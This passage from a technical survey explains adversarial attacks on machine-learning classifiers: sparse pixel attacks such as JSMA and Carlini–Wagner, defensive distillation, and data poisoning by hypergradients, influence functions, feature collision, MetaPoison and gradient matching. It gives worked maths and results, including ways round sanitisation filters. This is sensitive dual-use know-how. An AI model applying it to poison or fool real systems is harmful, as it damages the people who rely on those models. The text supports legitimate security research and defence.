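The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the l0 attack starts with every pixel available and eliminates them one at a time, unlike JSMA, which starts with no changed pixels and adds to them. It first runs the l2 attack on all the pixels. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the derivative of f with respect to that pixel, which estimates how much the change contributed, and permanently restores the original value of the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution. The l2 attack runs again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous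 solution, and the process repeats until the l2 attack fails. (Restoring the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.)

The l∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation, so gradient descent reduces that entry while another grows to replace it as the largest. Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack therefore penalises every entry above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the entries fit below it.

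They compared the l0 attack with JSMA on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, this time with no limit on the number of changes:

| Average number of changes | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, random target | CIFAR-10, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 16 | 33 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA on logits | 56 | 180 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA on softmax outputs | 45 | 100 | 110 | 240 |

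Every attack in the table succeeded on every image, except JSMA on logits, which reached the hardest MNIST target only 98 per cent of the time. But 180 pixels is 23 per cent of an MNIST image, well above the level at which Papernot and colleagues' participants began to misread the digits. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded and changed an average of 410 pixels for a random target, or about 0.5 per cent of the image. Its gains under l∞ were smaller. On MNIST, it needed an average change of 0.16 for a random target, compared with 0.19 for BIM, the iterative gradient-sign attack.

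Papernot and colleagues also ran JSMA on an all-black image to see what shape the network associated with each digit, and it produced recognisable zeros, twos, threes and fives. Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their own attacks and recognised none of the digits. The shapes in the earlier experiment were therefore partly due to JSMA's inefficiency, and are weak evidence that the network had learned what digits look like.

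### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner mainly wanted to test *defensive distillation*, a defence that had seemed to reduce attackers' success rate from 95 to 0.5 per cent. The developer trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities. The softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, usually 100, during training but not at test time. The test-time logits are therefore about 100 times larger than usual, which masks the softmax gradients. This stopped the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used to test the defence, because it relied on softmax outputs. The Carlini–Wagner l0 attack still succeeded on every MNIST digit, changing 19 pixels on average instead of the 16 it changed without the defence.

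Researchers disagree about whether JSMA on logits also fails. Carlini and Wagner reported that it does, and attributed the failure to JSMA giving every class equal importance. If a pixel would raise the target logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA may reject the pixel, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. They argued that distillation magnifies this fault. But in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) reported that on networks distilled at T = 100, JSMA on logits succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, while the softmax version succeeded on 0.1 per cent of MNIST images and 4.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

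Wiyatno and Xu's result is easier to explain, because multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies every JSMA score by 10,000, which changes neither the ranking of the pairs nor the signs in the conditions. But a distilled network isn't an exact rescaling of an ordinary one, so this argument isn't conclusive. Their test was also easier in one respect, since they counted only the target class that took the fewest steps for each image.

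### Variants of JSMA

Wiyatno and Xu removed two of the choices that JSMA leaves to the attacker. Their *non-targeted* JSMA lowers the score of the true class and accepts any wrong answer. At each step, *maximal* JSMA considers every class as a possible target and both increases and decreases, then changes the pair of features with the highest saliency. It also records past changes so it doesn't undo them.

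On networks distilled at T = 1, which gives no protection, maximal JSMA on softmax outputs changed an average of 14.1 pixels on MNIST. Ordinary JSMA changed 17.9 when it increased pixel values and 16.9 when it decreased them. On CIFAR-10, the maximal version did worse than the increasing version of ordinary JSMA, with 19.1 changes against 15.5. However, Wiyatno and Xu had run ordinary JSMA against every wrong class and kept the best result for each image, so these figures compare the maximal version with the best of nine attempts.

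*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) addresses JSMA's equal treatment of the competing classes. Suppose a model gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, class 2 a probability of 0.49 and class 3 a probability of 0.01, and the attacker wants class 2. Lowering the probability of class 1 helps, but class 3 can fall by at most 0.01 and any further classes can't fall at all. *Weighted* JSMA therefore multiplies each competing class's derivative by that class's probability before adding them up. If a pixel has a derivative of −2 for a class with probability 0.9 and +15 for a class with probability 0.0001, ordinary JSMA adds these to get +13 and rejects the pixel. The weighted sum is about −1.8, so the pixel passes.

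The weights come from the derivative of the target's log-probability. The softmax version of JSMA already contains them for the same reason, which may be why it needed to change fewer pixels than the logit version on MNIST in both earlier studies.

*Taylor* JSMA also multiplies each derivative by the room the feature has left. A pixel at 0.95 with a slope of 2 can add only about 0.1 to the target logit before it reaches 1, while a pixel at 0.2 with a slope of 0.5 can add 0.4. Combey and colleagues tested all three versions on logits, with a limit of 56 steps:

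| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: success | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST: average features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10: success | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10: average features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

JSMA's 87 per cent success rate on MNIST is ten points below the original result under the same limit, which Combey and colleagues attribute to their more accurate network. On another network, closer to the original, JSMA succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time and both new versions more than 99.5 per cent. JSMA's success rate evidently depends a good deal on the network, even when the architecture and dataset are nominally the same.

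The Carlini–Wagner l0 attack still needed fewer changes, about 25 on a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, but it took about an hour and a half to turn one image into the nine other classes, compared with 100 seconds for the weighted and Taylor versions. Carlini and Wagner had described their attack as only 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised JSMA, so part of this gap probably comes from the software.

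Combey and colleagues also combined the weights with the non-targeted and maximal versions and attacked a classifier of German traffic signs. On 1,000 images, weighted maximal JSMA succeeded 99.37 per cent of the time with 15.5 changes on average, and took under two hours. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 97.81 per cent of the time with 13.6 changes and took three days. All the variants still search over pairs, and Combey and colleagues concede that their attacks don't scale to large images either.

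In a black-box test on the same signs, they trained a surrogate on the target's outputs and attacked the surrogate. With 1 per cent of the features changed, the non-targeted Taylor attack on softmax outputs fooled the surrogate 80.1 per cent of the time and the target 50.3 per cent. With 5 per cent changed, the figures were 100 and 77.2 per cent. An attack that stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the input, as JSMA normally does, will therefore often stop too early to fool the target.

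### Newer l0 attacks

Later attacks mostly avoid pairs by changing many features at once and then reducing how many are changed. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count of changed features with a smooth function that has a gradient. A change of size δ in one feature adds δ²/(δ² + σ) to the total, where σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 therefore counts as almost a whole feature (0.996), while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09.

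Each iteration of σ-zero takes a gradient step that lowers both the classification margin and this smooth count. It then sets to zero any change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises while the image fools the model, removing more changes, and falls when the image stops fooling it. The attack keeps the successful image with the fewest changes. In the σ-zero paper, Cinà and colleagues compared it with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 models and reported that it had the best success rate, used the fewest changes and ran most efficiently. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also smooths the l0 norm, and extends the idea to whole pixels and groups of pixels.

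Other attacks set a limit in advance on how many pixels can change. PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step and keeps only as many changes as the limit allows. *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on attacking image segmentation, notes that PGD₀ tends to get stuck in local optima. Sparse-PGD splits the change into a mask, which selects the pixels, and a set of values for them, and updates both by gradient.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests several of these attacks at fixed pixel budgets, with less favourable results for σ-zero. On adversarially robust CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero and PGD₀ failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two versions of Sparse-PGD and a random search called Sparse-RS. These results don't quite contradict those of Cinà and colleagues, who designed σ-zero to minimise the number of changes rather than to succeed within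 a set number, and who counted the three colour values of a pixel separately.

The 2026 paper also examines whether a gradient, which describes the effect of very small changes, can predict the effect of a full pixel change, such as from black to white. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, and on two of those, changing the pixels with the best predicted effects made the attack slightly worse on average. The sign of the gradient was more dependable. On the CIFAR-10 models, it identified the best of the eight extreme colours for a pixel in 26 to 36 per cent of cases, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

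These measurements come from a different search, but they are relevant to JSMA, which relies on the same kind of prediction and never checks whether a change has helped. To address this problem, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces an attack that uses the gradient to suggest pixels, with some randomness, and keeps a change only if the true loss improves. It came within one percentage point of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it in 17 of 18 settings, using less than half the maximum computation. When the attack kept every suggested change, it failed on a further 9 to 29 per cent of the images.

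### How JSMA differs from FGSM

JSMA is designed to make the model predict a chosen class, whereas FGSM is usually used to cause any misclassification. An attacker can target FGSM by lowering the loss for a chosen class, but a single step rarely produces that class. Even with a search over ε, Carlini and Wagner reached a random target on only 42 per cent of MNIST images, 51 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 2 per cent of ImageNet images. BIM, targeted in the same way, succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on all three. Recomputing the gradient therefore matters more for reaching a chosen class than using a saliency map.

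In general, the remaining difference between JSMA and the gradient-sign attacks is that JSMA's budget limits the number of features changed rather than the size of each change. Papernot and colleagues expected this to help with malware, where most features are harder to alter than pixels. Other researchers have since used JSMA on network traffic and graphs.

Because of this difference, a direct comparison can favour either attack. Combey and colleagues compared FGSM with non-targeted Taylor JSMA, without a limit on the number of changes, and reported that JSMA had a higher success rate and smaller l0, l1 and l2 distances. But they used the ε that gave FGSM its best results, which was 0.75 on MNIST and 0.9 on traffic signs, large enough to ruin most images. On CIFAR-10, where ε was 0.05, FGSM had the smaller l2 distance by their own figures, 2.74 against 2.93, though it succeeded on 88.2 per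 cent of the images and JSMA on all of them.

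## Attacks on training: following the gradient through learning

Gradient-sign and saliency-map attacks use the gradients of a trained model. An attacker who alters training data needs the hypergradient instead, which also accounts for how the poisoned data will change the model during training.

### The bilevel problem

Suppose the attacker can add one point to a clean training set. The point has a fixed label, and the attacker chooses its features x. The attacker also has a validation set of clean, correctly labelled examples on which to measure the damage. Two functions describe the situation:

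- J(w, x) is the learner's training objective, computed on the clean training data plus the poison at x, including any penalty on large weights.
- V(w) is the loss on the validation set for a model with parameters w.

The attacker's problem, as Demontis and colleagues formulate it, is then:

maximise V(w\*) over x, where w\* is the w that minimises J(w, x)

The poison does not appear in V, so it can do harm only by changing w\*. If the validation set resembles ordinary test data, the result is availability poisoning. For targeted poisoning, the attacker replaces the validation set with a few chosen inputs.

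In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) note that such problems are strongly NP-hard, and that the attacker's objective is generally non-convex even when the learner's is convex. In practice, attackers follow a gradient to a local maximum. Attackers with several poisoning points often optimise them one at a time or in small batches.

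### Deriving the hypergradient

By the chain rule, the effect of moving the poison is its effect on the parameters multiplied by their effect on the validation loss:

dV/dx = (∂w\*/∂x)ᵀ ∇w V

(Kernel SVMs need an extra term, because their scores depend directly on the training points as well as on the fitted parameters.)

The attacker can compute ∇w V with one backward pass over the validation data. The other factor is harder because w\* is the result of an optimisation, and there is usually no formula for it. But the attacker does know that the gradient of the training objective is zero at its minimum:

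∇w J(w\*, x) = 0

If the poison moves slightly and the learner retrains, w\* shifts so that this equation still holds. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero, and so does its derivative with respect to x:

∇x∇w J + (∂w\*/∂x)ᵀ ∇²w J = 0

Solving for ∂w\*/∂x and substituting the result into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

dV/dx = −(∇x∇w J) (∇²w J)⁻¹ ∇w V

Its three factors, from right to left, are:

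- **∇w V**, the effect of each parameter on the validation loss.
- **(∇²w J)⁻¹**, the inverse of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. A large Hessian means that the data hold the parameters firmly in place, so its inverse measures how far they give way when something pushes them.
- **∇x∇w J**, the change in the poison's push on the parameters when its features change. Only the poison's own loss contributes to this factor, because the clean points don't depend on x.

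The attacker moves the poison along the hypergradient, pulls it back into the permitted range, retrains the model and repeats. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, this typically took about a hundred iterations to converge. PGD takes similar steps but doesn't retrain the model.

### A learner that takes the mean

Consider a learner that estimates a single number w by minimising half the sum of squared distances to its data points. The answer is their mean. With nine clean points whose mean is 0 and one poison at x = 1, the estimate is 0.1. If the true value is 0, the attacker wants to raise V = w²/2, half the squared error. The three factors are:

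- ∇w V = w = 0.1
- ∇²w J = 10, because each of the ten points adds 1, so the inverse is 0.1
- ∇x∇w J = −1, because the poison contributes w − x to the gradient

The hypergradient is −(−1) × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In this case, we can check it against a formula. The estimate is x/10, so V is x²/200, and its slope at x = 1 is also 0.01.

The input gradient of the poison's own loss is very different. That loss is (w − x)²/2, and with w held at 0.1, its slope with respect to x is x − w = 0.9. This is the rate at which the poison's fit would worsen as x increased if the learner did not respond.

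The clean points dilute the poison's effect in two ways. Moving the poison by 1 moves the mean by only 0.1, and the estimate is still so close to the true value that the squared error rises slowly. With 999 clean points instead of nine, the hypergradient would be one millionth, while the input gradient would rise to 0.999.

An attacker could compensate for a difference in size by changing the step length, but the two gradients can also point in opposite directions. Suppose the true value is 0.2 and the nine clean points happen to have a mean of 0. The estimate of 0.1 is now too low, and raising the poison would bring it closer to the truth. The hypergradient is −0.01, so an attacker following it would correctly lower the poison, but the input gradient is still 0.9, so an attacker following that would raise it.

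### The exact attack on support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack computes exactly how a trained SVM changes when a poison point moves, as long as the move is small. Training gives each point a weight α between 0 and a limit C that the developer sets. Points beyond the margin on the correct side get a weight of 0, points that violate the margin get C, and points exactly on the margin usually get something in between.

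The attack assumes that every point stays in its group when the poison moves. The points on the margin must then stay on it, which gives linear equations for the changes in their weights and in the constant b. The method also works for SVMs with non-linear kernels. Earlier attacks on such models could only place the poison in the kernel's transformed space, where an attacker has no practical way to insert data.

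The gradient is exact only until a point changes group, so Biggio and colleagues kept the step small and fixed. The gradient is also proportional to the poison's weight. If the poison moves well away from the boundary, on the side that matches its false label, its weight falls to 0 and the attack stops. Starting from a mislabelled copy of a real point helps avoid this, as long as the copy is not too close to the class whose label it carries.

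On artificial two-dimensional data, the attack on a linear SVM pushed the poison point into a corner of the permitted area, because the validation loss kept rising with distance. With a radial basis function kernel, which gives each point mainly local influence, the attack found a maximum of the loss inside the area. Unless constrained, an attack on a linear model may therefore produce extreme points, which are easy to filter out.

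The attack is best known for the damage that a single poisoning point did on MNIST. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explains that each single-point result was the best of five attempts from different starting points. Without restarts, the attacker needed to control at least 4 to 6 per cent of the training data to do the same damage.

### Influence functions

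A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. The attacker can instead look for the vector v that satisfies

(∇²w J) v = ∇w V

Iterative methods such as conjugate gradients can solve this linear system for v using only Hessian-vector products, which don't require storing the Hessian. The hypergradient is then −(∇x∇w J) v. The vector v is the same for every poison in the training set, so the attacker has to solve for it only once per step.

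The inverse Hessian also appears in *influence functions*, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang applied to machine-learning models in 2017. An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training point were weighted slightly more or less. Giving a point z a small extra weight ε shifts the parameters by about −ε (∇²w J)⁻¹ ∇w ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the loss at z.

This is a linear approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows. In the mean example, the nine clean points alone give an estimate of 0 and a Hessian of 9. The influence function predicts that adding one poison at 1 will raise the estimate to 1/9, or about 0.111, but the true value is 0.1. For nine poisons at 1, it predicts 1, but the true value is 0.5. Attackers can limit the error by moving the poisons in small steps and refitting the model after each step.

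Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, used influence functions in an attack that also reduces the number of points to optimise. They showed that for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, an attacker can put all the poisons at two distinct locations and do as much damage as by spreading them more widely. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) point out in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that the proof allows fractional copies of a point, so it does not guarantee the same result for an attacker who must insert a fixed whole number of points in each class.

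### Differentiating through the training steps

The derivation above assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers often stop earlier. An attacker can avoid this assumption by treating training as a long calculation and differentiating through its steps. In gradient descent with step size η, each update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇w J(wₜ, x)

The poison affects every update. *Reverse-mode differentiation* starts from ∇w V at the final parameters and works backwards through the updates, adding up the poison's effect on each.

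Take the mean learner again, starting at w = 0 with η = 0.05 and a true value of 0. Each step halves the distance to the final estimate:

| Training steps | Estimate w | Hypergradient through those steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.0077 |
| 10 | 0.0999 | 0.00998 |
| Full training | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Ten steps are almost as good as full training here. A model that learns slowly in some directions would need many more, and a short calculation would miss effects that build up late in training.

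The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, and storing them all can take a lot of memory. *Back-gradient optimisation*, which Muñoz-González and colleagues applied to poisoning in 2017, recovers the parameters by running the updates in reverse. It also lets the attacker compute each hypergradient without training the model fully. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used truncated reverse-mode differentiation in 2026 to poison linear regression and feed-forward neural networks. Attacks on larger networks usually need cruder approximations.

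### Where the hypergradient fails

The formula with the inverse Hessian is valid only if training has a single, well-determined solution nearby. If a dataset contains the same feature twice, only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, so a learner with no penalty on its weights has infinitely many best solutions and the Hessian has no inverse. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) warn that when there are several best solutions, the attacker's objective can have several values for the same poison and can jump as the poison changes.

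A *ridge penalty*, λ times the sum of the squared weights, removes such ties. Moreira Costa and colleagues prove that logistic regression with any positive λ has exactly one best solution, because the penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. The penalty is commonly used to limit overfitting, but by making the solution unique, it also makes the attacker's calculation well defined.

Nearly flat directions amplify errors even when the inverse exists. If the curvature in one direction is 0.001, the inverse multiplies any component in that direction by 1,000, so an error of 0.01 in ∇w V along it becomes an error of 10. Such a Hessian is *ill-conditioned*, and iterative solvers also converge slowly on it. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes the calculation more stable, but the attacker then gets the hypergradient of a slightly different learner.

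Deep networks have non-convex losses with many minima, and the gradient is also zero at saddle points and maxima. Even at a true minimum, the formula predicts only how that solution would move. If the developer retrains the network from another random start, it may reach a different solution, where the poison may have a different effect.

Decision trees and random forests have no useful derivative. Moving a training point slightly usually leaves a tree unchanged, but if the point crosses a threshold, the tree's structure changes abruptly. Demontis and colleagues suggest computing the attack on a differentiable surrogate model instead, though this depends on the attack transferring to the tree or forest.

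Some learners are differentiable nearly everywhere but have kinks. *Elastic-net* regression, for example, combines a ridge penalty with an l1 penalty, which can keep a weight at exactly zero until the data change enough to make it nonzero. Solla and Royset smooth out the kinks, compute hypergradients at several nearby points and combine them into one step.

They tested this on synthetic data with 100 training points and 50 features. The attacker could change the responses (the numbers that the regression learns to predict) but not the features. The attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the version, while the best of 2,000 random changes raised it to 11.3. The paper describes the result as more than double the clean error, but most of its figures are slightly less than double. On separate test data, the error under attack was between 12.7 and 13.4,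 so some of the damage was probably specific to the validation set.

Solla and Royset limit the squared length of the change to 3 per cent of the squared length of the responses, so the change can be up to about 17 per cent as long as the responses. They call the change small, at 3 per cent of the size of the responses.

### Logistic regression

In logistic regression, each training point adds to the Hessian in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the positive class. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Clean points that the model already classifies confidently therefore do little to dilute a poisoned point's effect on the parameters, so the number of clean points alone doesn't determine the dilution.

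Moreira Costa and colleagues attacked logistic regression without computing the hypergradient explicitly. They gave an optimiser both the poisons and the model's parameters as unknowns, and required ∇w J to be zero so that the parameters in any solution would be those of a properly trained model. The attacker could set each feature of a poison to any value between that feature's minimum and maximum in the clean training data. They fixed the poisons' labels in advance, dividing them about equally between the two classes.

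They tested the attack on eight datasets, with five random splits of each. The table gives the average fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, when the number of poisons was 5 or 20 per cent of the number of clean training points:

| Dataset | 5% poisons | 20% poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Spam email (Spambase) | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| US colleges | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Counterfeit banknotes | 13.2 | 28.7 |
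| Orange juice brands | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Forensic glass | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Breast cancer biopsies | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Stock market direction | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The stock market model was only 51.2 per cent accurate before the attack, so the small drop in its accuracy is not a sign of robustness. On the spam data, accuracy hardly fell after the first 5 per cent of poisons, but the loss that the attacker was maximising kept rising, which can happen when a model becomes more confident in its errors without making many more of them.

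Moreira Costa and colleagues suggested possible reasons for the differences between datasets, such as how far the clean points lie from the boundary, but did not test them. The attack averaged less than a second on every dataset except the spam data, where it took between 8 and 68 seconds. It found local solutions, so stronger attacks may exist. The researchers also used a global solver to look for an upper limit on the damage. Their reformulation of the problem gave much tighter limits within an hour, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult.

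The experiments included no defence. A filter might have caught some of the poisons, because they could combine feature values that never occur together in real data.

### Data sanitisation

*Data sanitisation* removes suspicious points from the training set before the final model is trained. Koh and colleagues studied five automatic filters, which remove points for different reasons:

- The L2 filter removes points far from the mean of their class.
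- The slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line between the two class means.
- The loss filter removes points that fit badly under a model trained on all the data.
- The SVD filter finds the directions in which the data mostly vary and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

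Koh and colleagues developed attacks that got past these defences, which none of the existing attacks they tested did. Even with the filters in place, 3 per cent poisoned data raised a linear SVM's error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam dataset and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB film reviews.

Part of the method was to put many poisons in the same place. In a group of six identical points, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter doesn't flag them. Grouping doesn't help against a filter based on class means, which a few poisons can hardly shift. For that kind of filter, Koh and colleagues added the filter's limits to the attacker's optimisation problem, so that any solution would pass.

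One of their attacks also avoids differentiating through training. It first chooses *decoy parameters*, which have high error on test data but fairly low error on the training data. It then looks for poisons that make the gradient of the training objective zero at those parameters, so that training would converge to them.

Suppose the mean learner has nine clean points with a mean of 0, and the attacker wants to move its estimate to 0.2. A single poison must be at 2, because 2/10 = 0.2. Two poisons can both be at 1.1, and three can all be at 0.8. An attacker with more poisons can therefore keep each of them closer to the clean data.

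Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. They tested only automatic filters, so the poisons might still look odd to a person. Their results show that passing these filters is weak evidence that a dataset is clean, but a real attacker who knows less might do less damage.

Regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small, is another possible defence, but its effect is disputed. Demontis and colleagues argue that it helps by reducing the size of the poisoning gradient. In an SVM, for example, a smaller C limits how much any single poisoned point can influence the model. Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation can make a model easier to poison, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. A point that the model never fits probably continues to affect its parameters. Both can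 be true, because Demontis and colleagues consider a small change to one poisoned point, while Koh and colleagues consider attacks optimised against the regularised model.

A defender could also let the learner adjust the penalty to the data. Moreira Costa and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues in which the learned penalty rose with the number of poisons. The larger penalty countered some of the instability the attacker was trying to cause, but it also pushed the weights towards zero. When a model's weights are near zero, its output depends little on its input.

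### Stealthy attacks on regression

In regression, the attacker can follow the hypergradient for a poison's response as well as its features, because the response is a continuous number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used this to design an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection:

maximise a × (damage) − (1 − a) × (detection risk)

The attacker ignores the risk when a = 1 and gives priority to avoiding detection when a = 0.1. The risk term is lowest for points about one standard deviation above or below the regression line fitted to clean data. It therefore moves the poison points towards the edge of the normal scatter, where they look ordinary but can still shift the fitted line.

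The attacker knows the training data and the type of model, but not which defence is in use. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances, against three defences:

- TRIM repeatedly fits the model and keeps only the points with the smallest errors.
- Huber regression uses a loss that gives large errors less weight.
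- SEVER removes points whose gradients stand out from the rest.

Lowering a made the attack stealthier but less damaging to an undefended model. The stealthier attack usually got past the defences, and at a = 0.1 most of them made the model worse than having no defence. TRIM, for example, can discard genuine points with large errors while keeping the poisons. Some defences also failed against the most aggressive attack unless poisons made up less than about 15 per cent of the data.

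Carnerero-Cano and colleagues then proposed a defence, *BayesClean*. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of uncertainty around each prediction, and rejects points outside that range. Unlike TRIM, it doesn't need an estimate of how many points are poisoned. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24 per cent of the data, even though it was given the correct number to remove, while BayesClean still filtered them out at 30 per cent.

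On the real datasets, BayesClean did better than most other defences once poisons exceeded about 20 to 30 per cent of the data, including when the attack was stealthy. At lower levels it was only competitive with them. Many attackers could not realistically poison that much data, though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that it is plausible when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. They did not design the attack to evade BayesClean, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who includes its rejection rule in the bilevel problem.

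## Poisoning deep networks by approximation

The hypergradient is well defined for many deep networks, but computing it exactly would mean differentiating through an entire training run, and repeating this after every change to the poisons. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) estimate that one such run takes about 100,000 steps for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A network with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so storing the parameters from every step would take about 4 terabytes. Running the updates in reverse avoids storing them all, but numerical errors grow with each step.

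Even an exact hypergradient would apply to only one training run, whose initial weights and data order the attacker usually doesn't know. Practical attacks therefore replace the hypergradient with an approximation that takes less computation, and they differ in which part of training they leave out.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, left out training altogether. Their attack makes a model misclassify one chosen image, the *target*, which the attacker can't alter. It might be a face photographed at a staffed security desk. The attacker takes a *base* image from the class that the model should wrongly output, and changes it to minimise

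‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

Here t is the target, b is the base, and f(x) is the list of values the network passes to its output layer. The first term moves the poison towards the target in this *feature space*. The second keeps it looking like the base, so that a human labeller will give it the base's label.

The attack repeats two steps, first moving the image down the gradient of the first term, then pulling every pixel part of the way back to the base. If the gradient step takes a pixel from its base value of 0.5 to 0.6 and the step size times β is 0.25, the second step moves it back to (0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5)/1.25 = 0.58. Although this is a poisoning attack, it uses the gradient with respect to the input.

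This works best in a common form of *transfer learning*, where the developer takes a network someone else trained, freezes everything except the output layer, and trains that layer on new data. The output layer draws a linear boundary in feature space, and training moves the boundary until the poison is on the side that matches its label. The target lies right next to the poison, so it usually ends up on that side too.

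Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 with 900 dog and 900 fish photographs. They added a single poison, about 0.06 per cent of the training data, and repeated the experiment for 1,099 targets. The attack succeeded every time, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was still 100 per cent when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, which used influence functions, succeeded 57 per cent of the time on the same task.

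However, the output layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues point out that one shouldn't expect a 100 per cent success rate on transfer learning in general.

The attack is much weaker if the developer retrains all the layers. In a test on CIFAR-10, retraining hardly moved the boundary in feature space. It instead changed the earlier layers so that they mapped the poison back to the other images of its class and away from the target. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each poison and used about 50 poisons, or 0.1 per cent of the data. The attack then succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time. The network in this test started from pre-trained weights, and Huang and colleagues report that feature collision fails when the victim trains from scratch.

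The attacker also needs to know the feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable on white-box models. When the extractor is unknown, it combines the feature distances from several extractors, normalised so that no single network dominates.

### A few steps of training

MetaPoison puts training back into the calculation, but only two steps of it at a time. The goal is still to give one target a chosen wrong label. The attacker trains 24 surrogate networks, each at a different stage of training, and repeats the following:

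1. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps on data that include the poisons.
2. Measure how far each copy is from giving the target the chosen label.
3. Average the results, differentiate back through the two steps, and change the poisons accordingly.
4. Train each surrogate a little further, and restart from new random weights any that have reached the end.

Differentiating through two training steps captures only part of a poison's effect. For the learner that takes the mean, it gave 0.0056 instead of the exact 0.01, but the sign was right. Huang and colleagues argue that a short calculation helps, because a precise hypergradient for one network produces poisons that fit that network too closely. The victim's network will have different initial weights, so they consider it more important that the poisons work at any stage of training and from any initial weights.

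Each pixel could change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, not counting a slight shift in the image's colours. Making 500 poisons, 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, took about six hours on one graphics processor. Each poison needed 5,760 forward and backward passes, not counting the initial training of the surrogates, compared with 12,000 for feature collision.

Huang and colleagues reported that MetaPoison outperformed feature collision by a large margin when the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained network, and also worked when the victim trained from scratch. It also fooled models trained by Google's Cloud AutoML service, which gave the attacker no access to the model. By default, their victims trained without weight decay or *data augmentation* (random changes to the training images), so those results describe a fairly simple training procedure. They tested weight decay and data augmentation separately.

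### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and colleagues, introduced *gradient matching*, which simplifies the calculation further. The attacker starts with a model trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed.

Let a be the gradient of the target's loss under the wrong label, taken with respect to the parameters. A training step along −a would make the model more likely to misclassify the target. The victim never trains on the target, only on data that includes the poisons, whose average gradient is p. A step of size η along −p changes the target's loss by about −η(p·a). The attacker therefore alters the poisons until p points in nearly the same direction as a, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

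Suppose a = (3, 4) and η = 0.1. If the poisons' gradient is p = (0.4, 0.3), its cosine with a is 0.96 and the step lowers the target's loss by 0.24. If p = (0.4, −0.3), the gradient has the same length, but its cosine with a is zero, so the step has no effect on the target.

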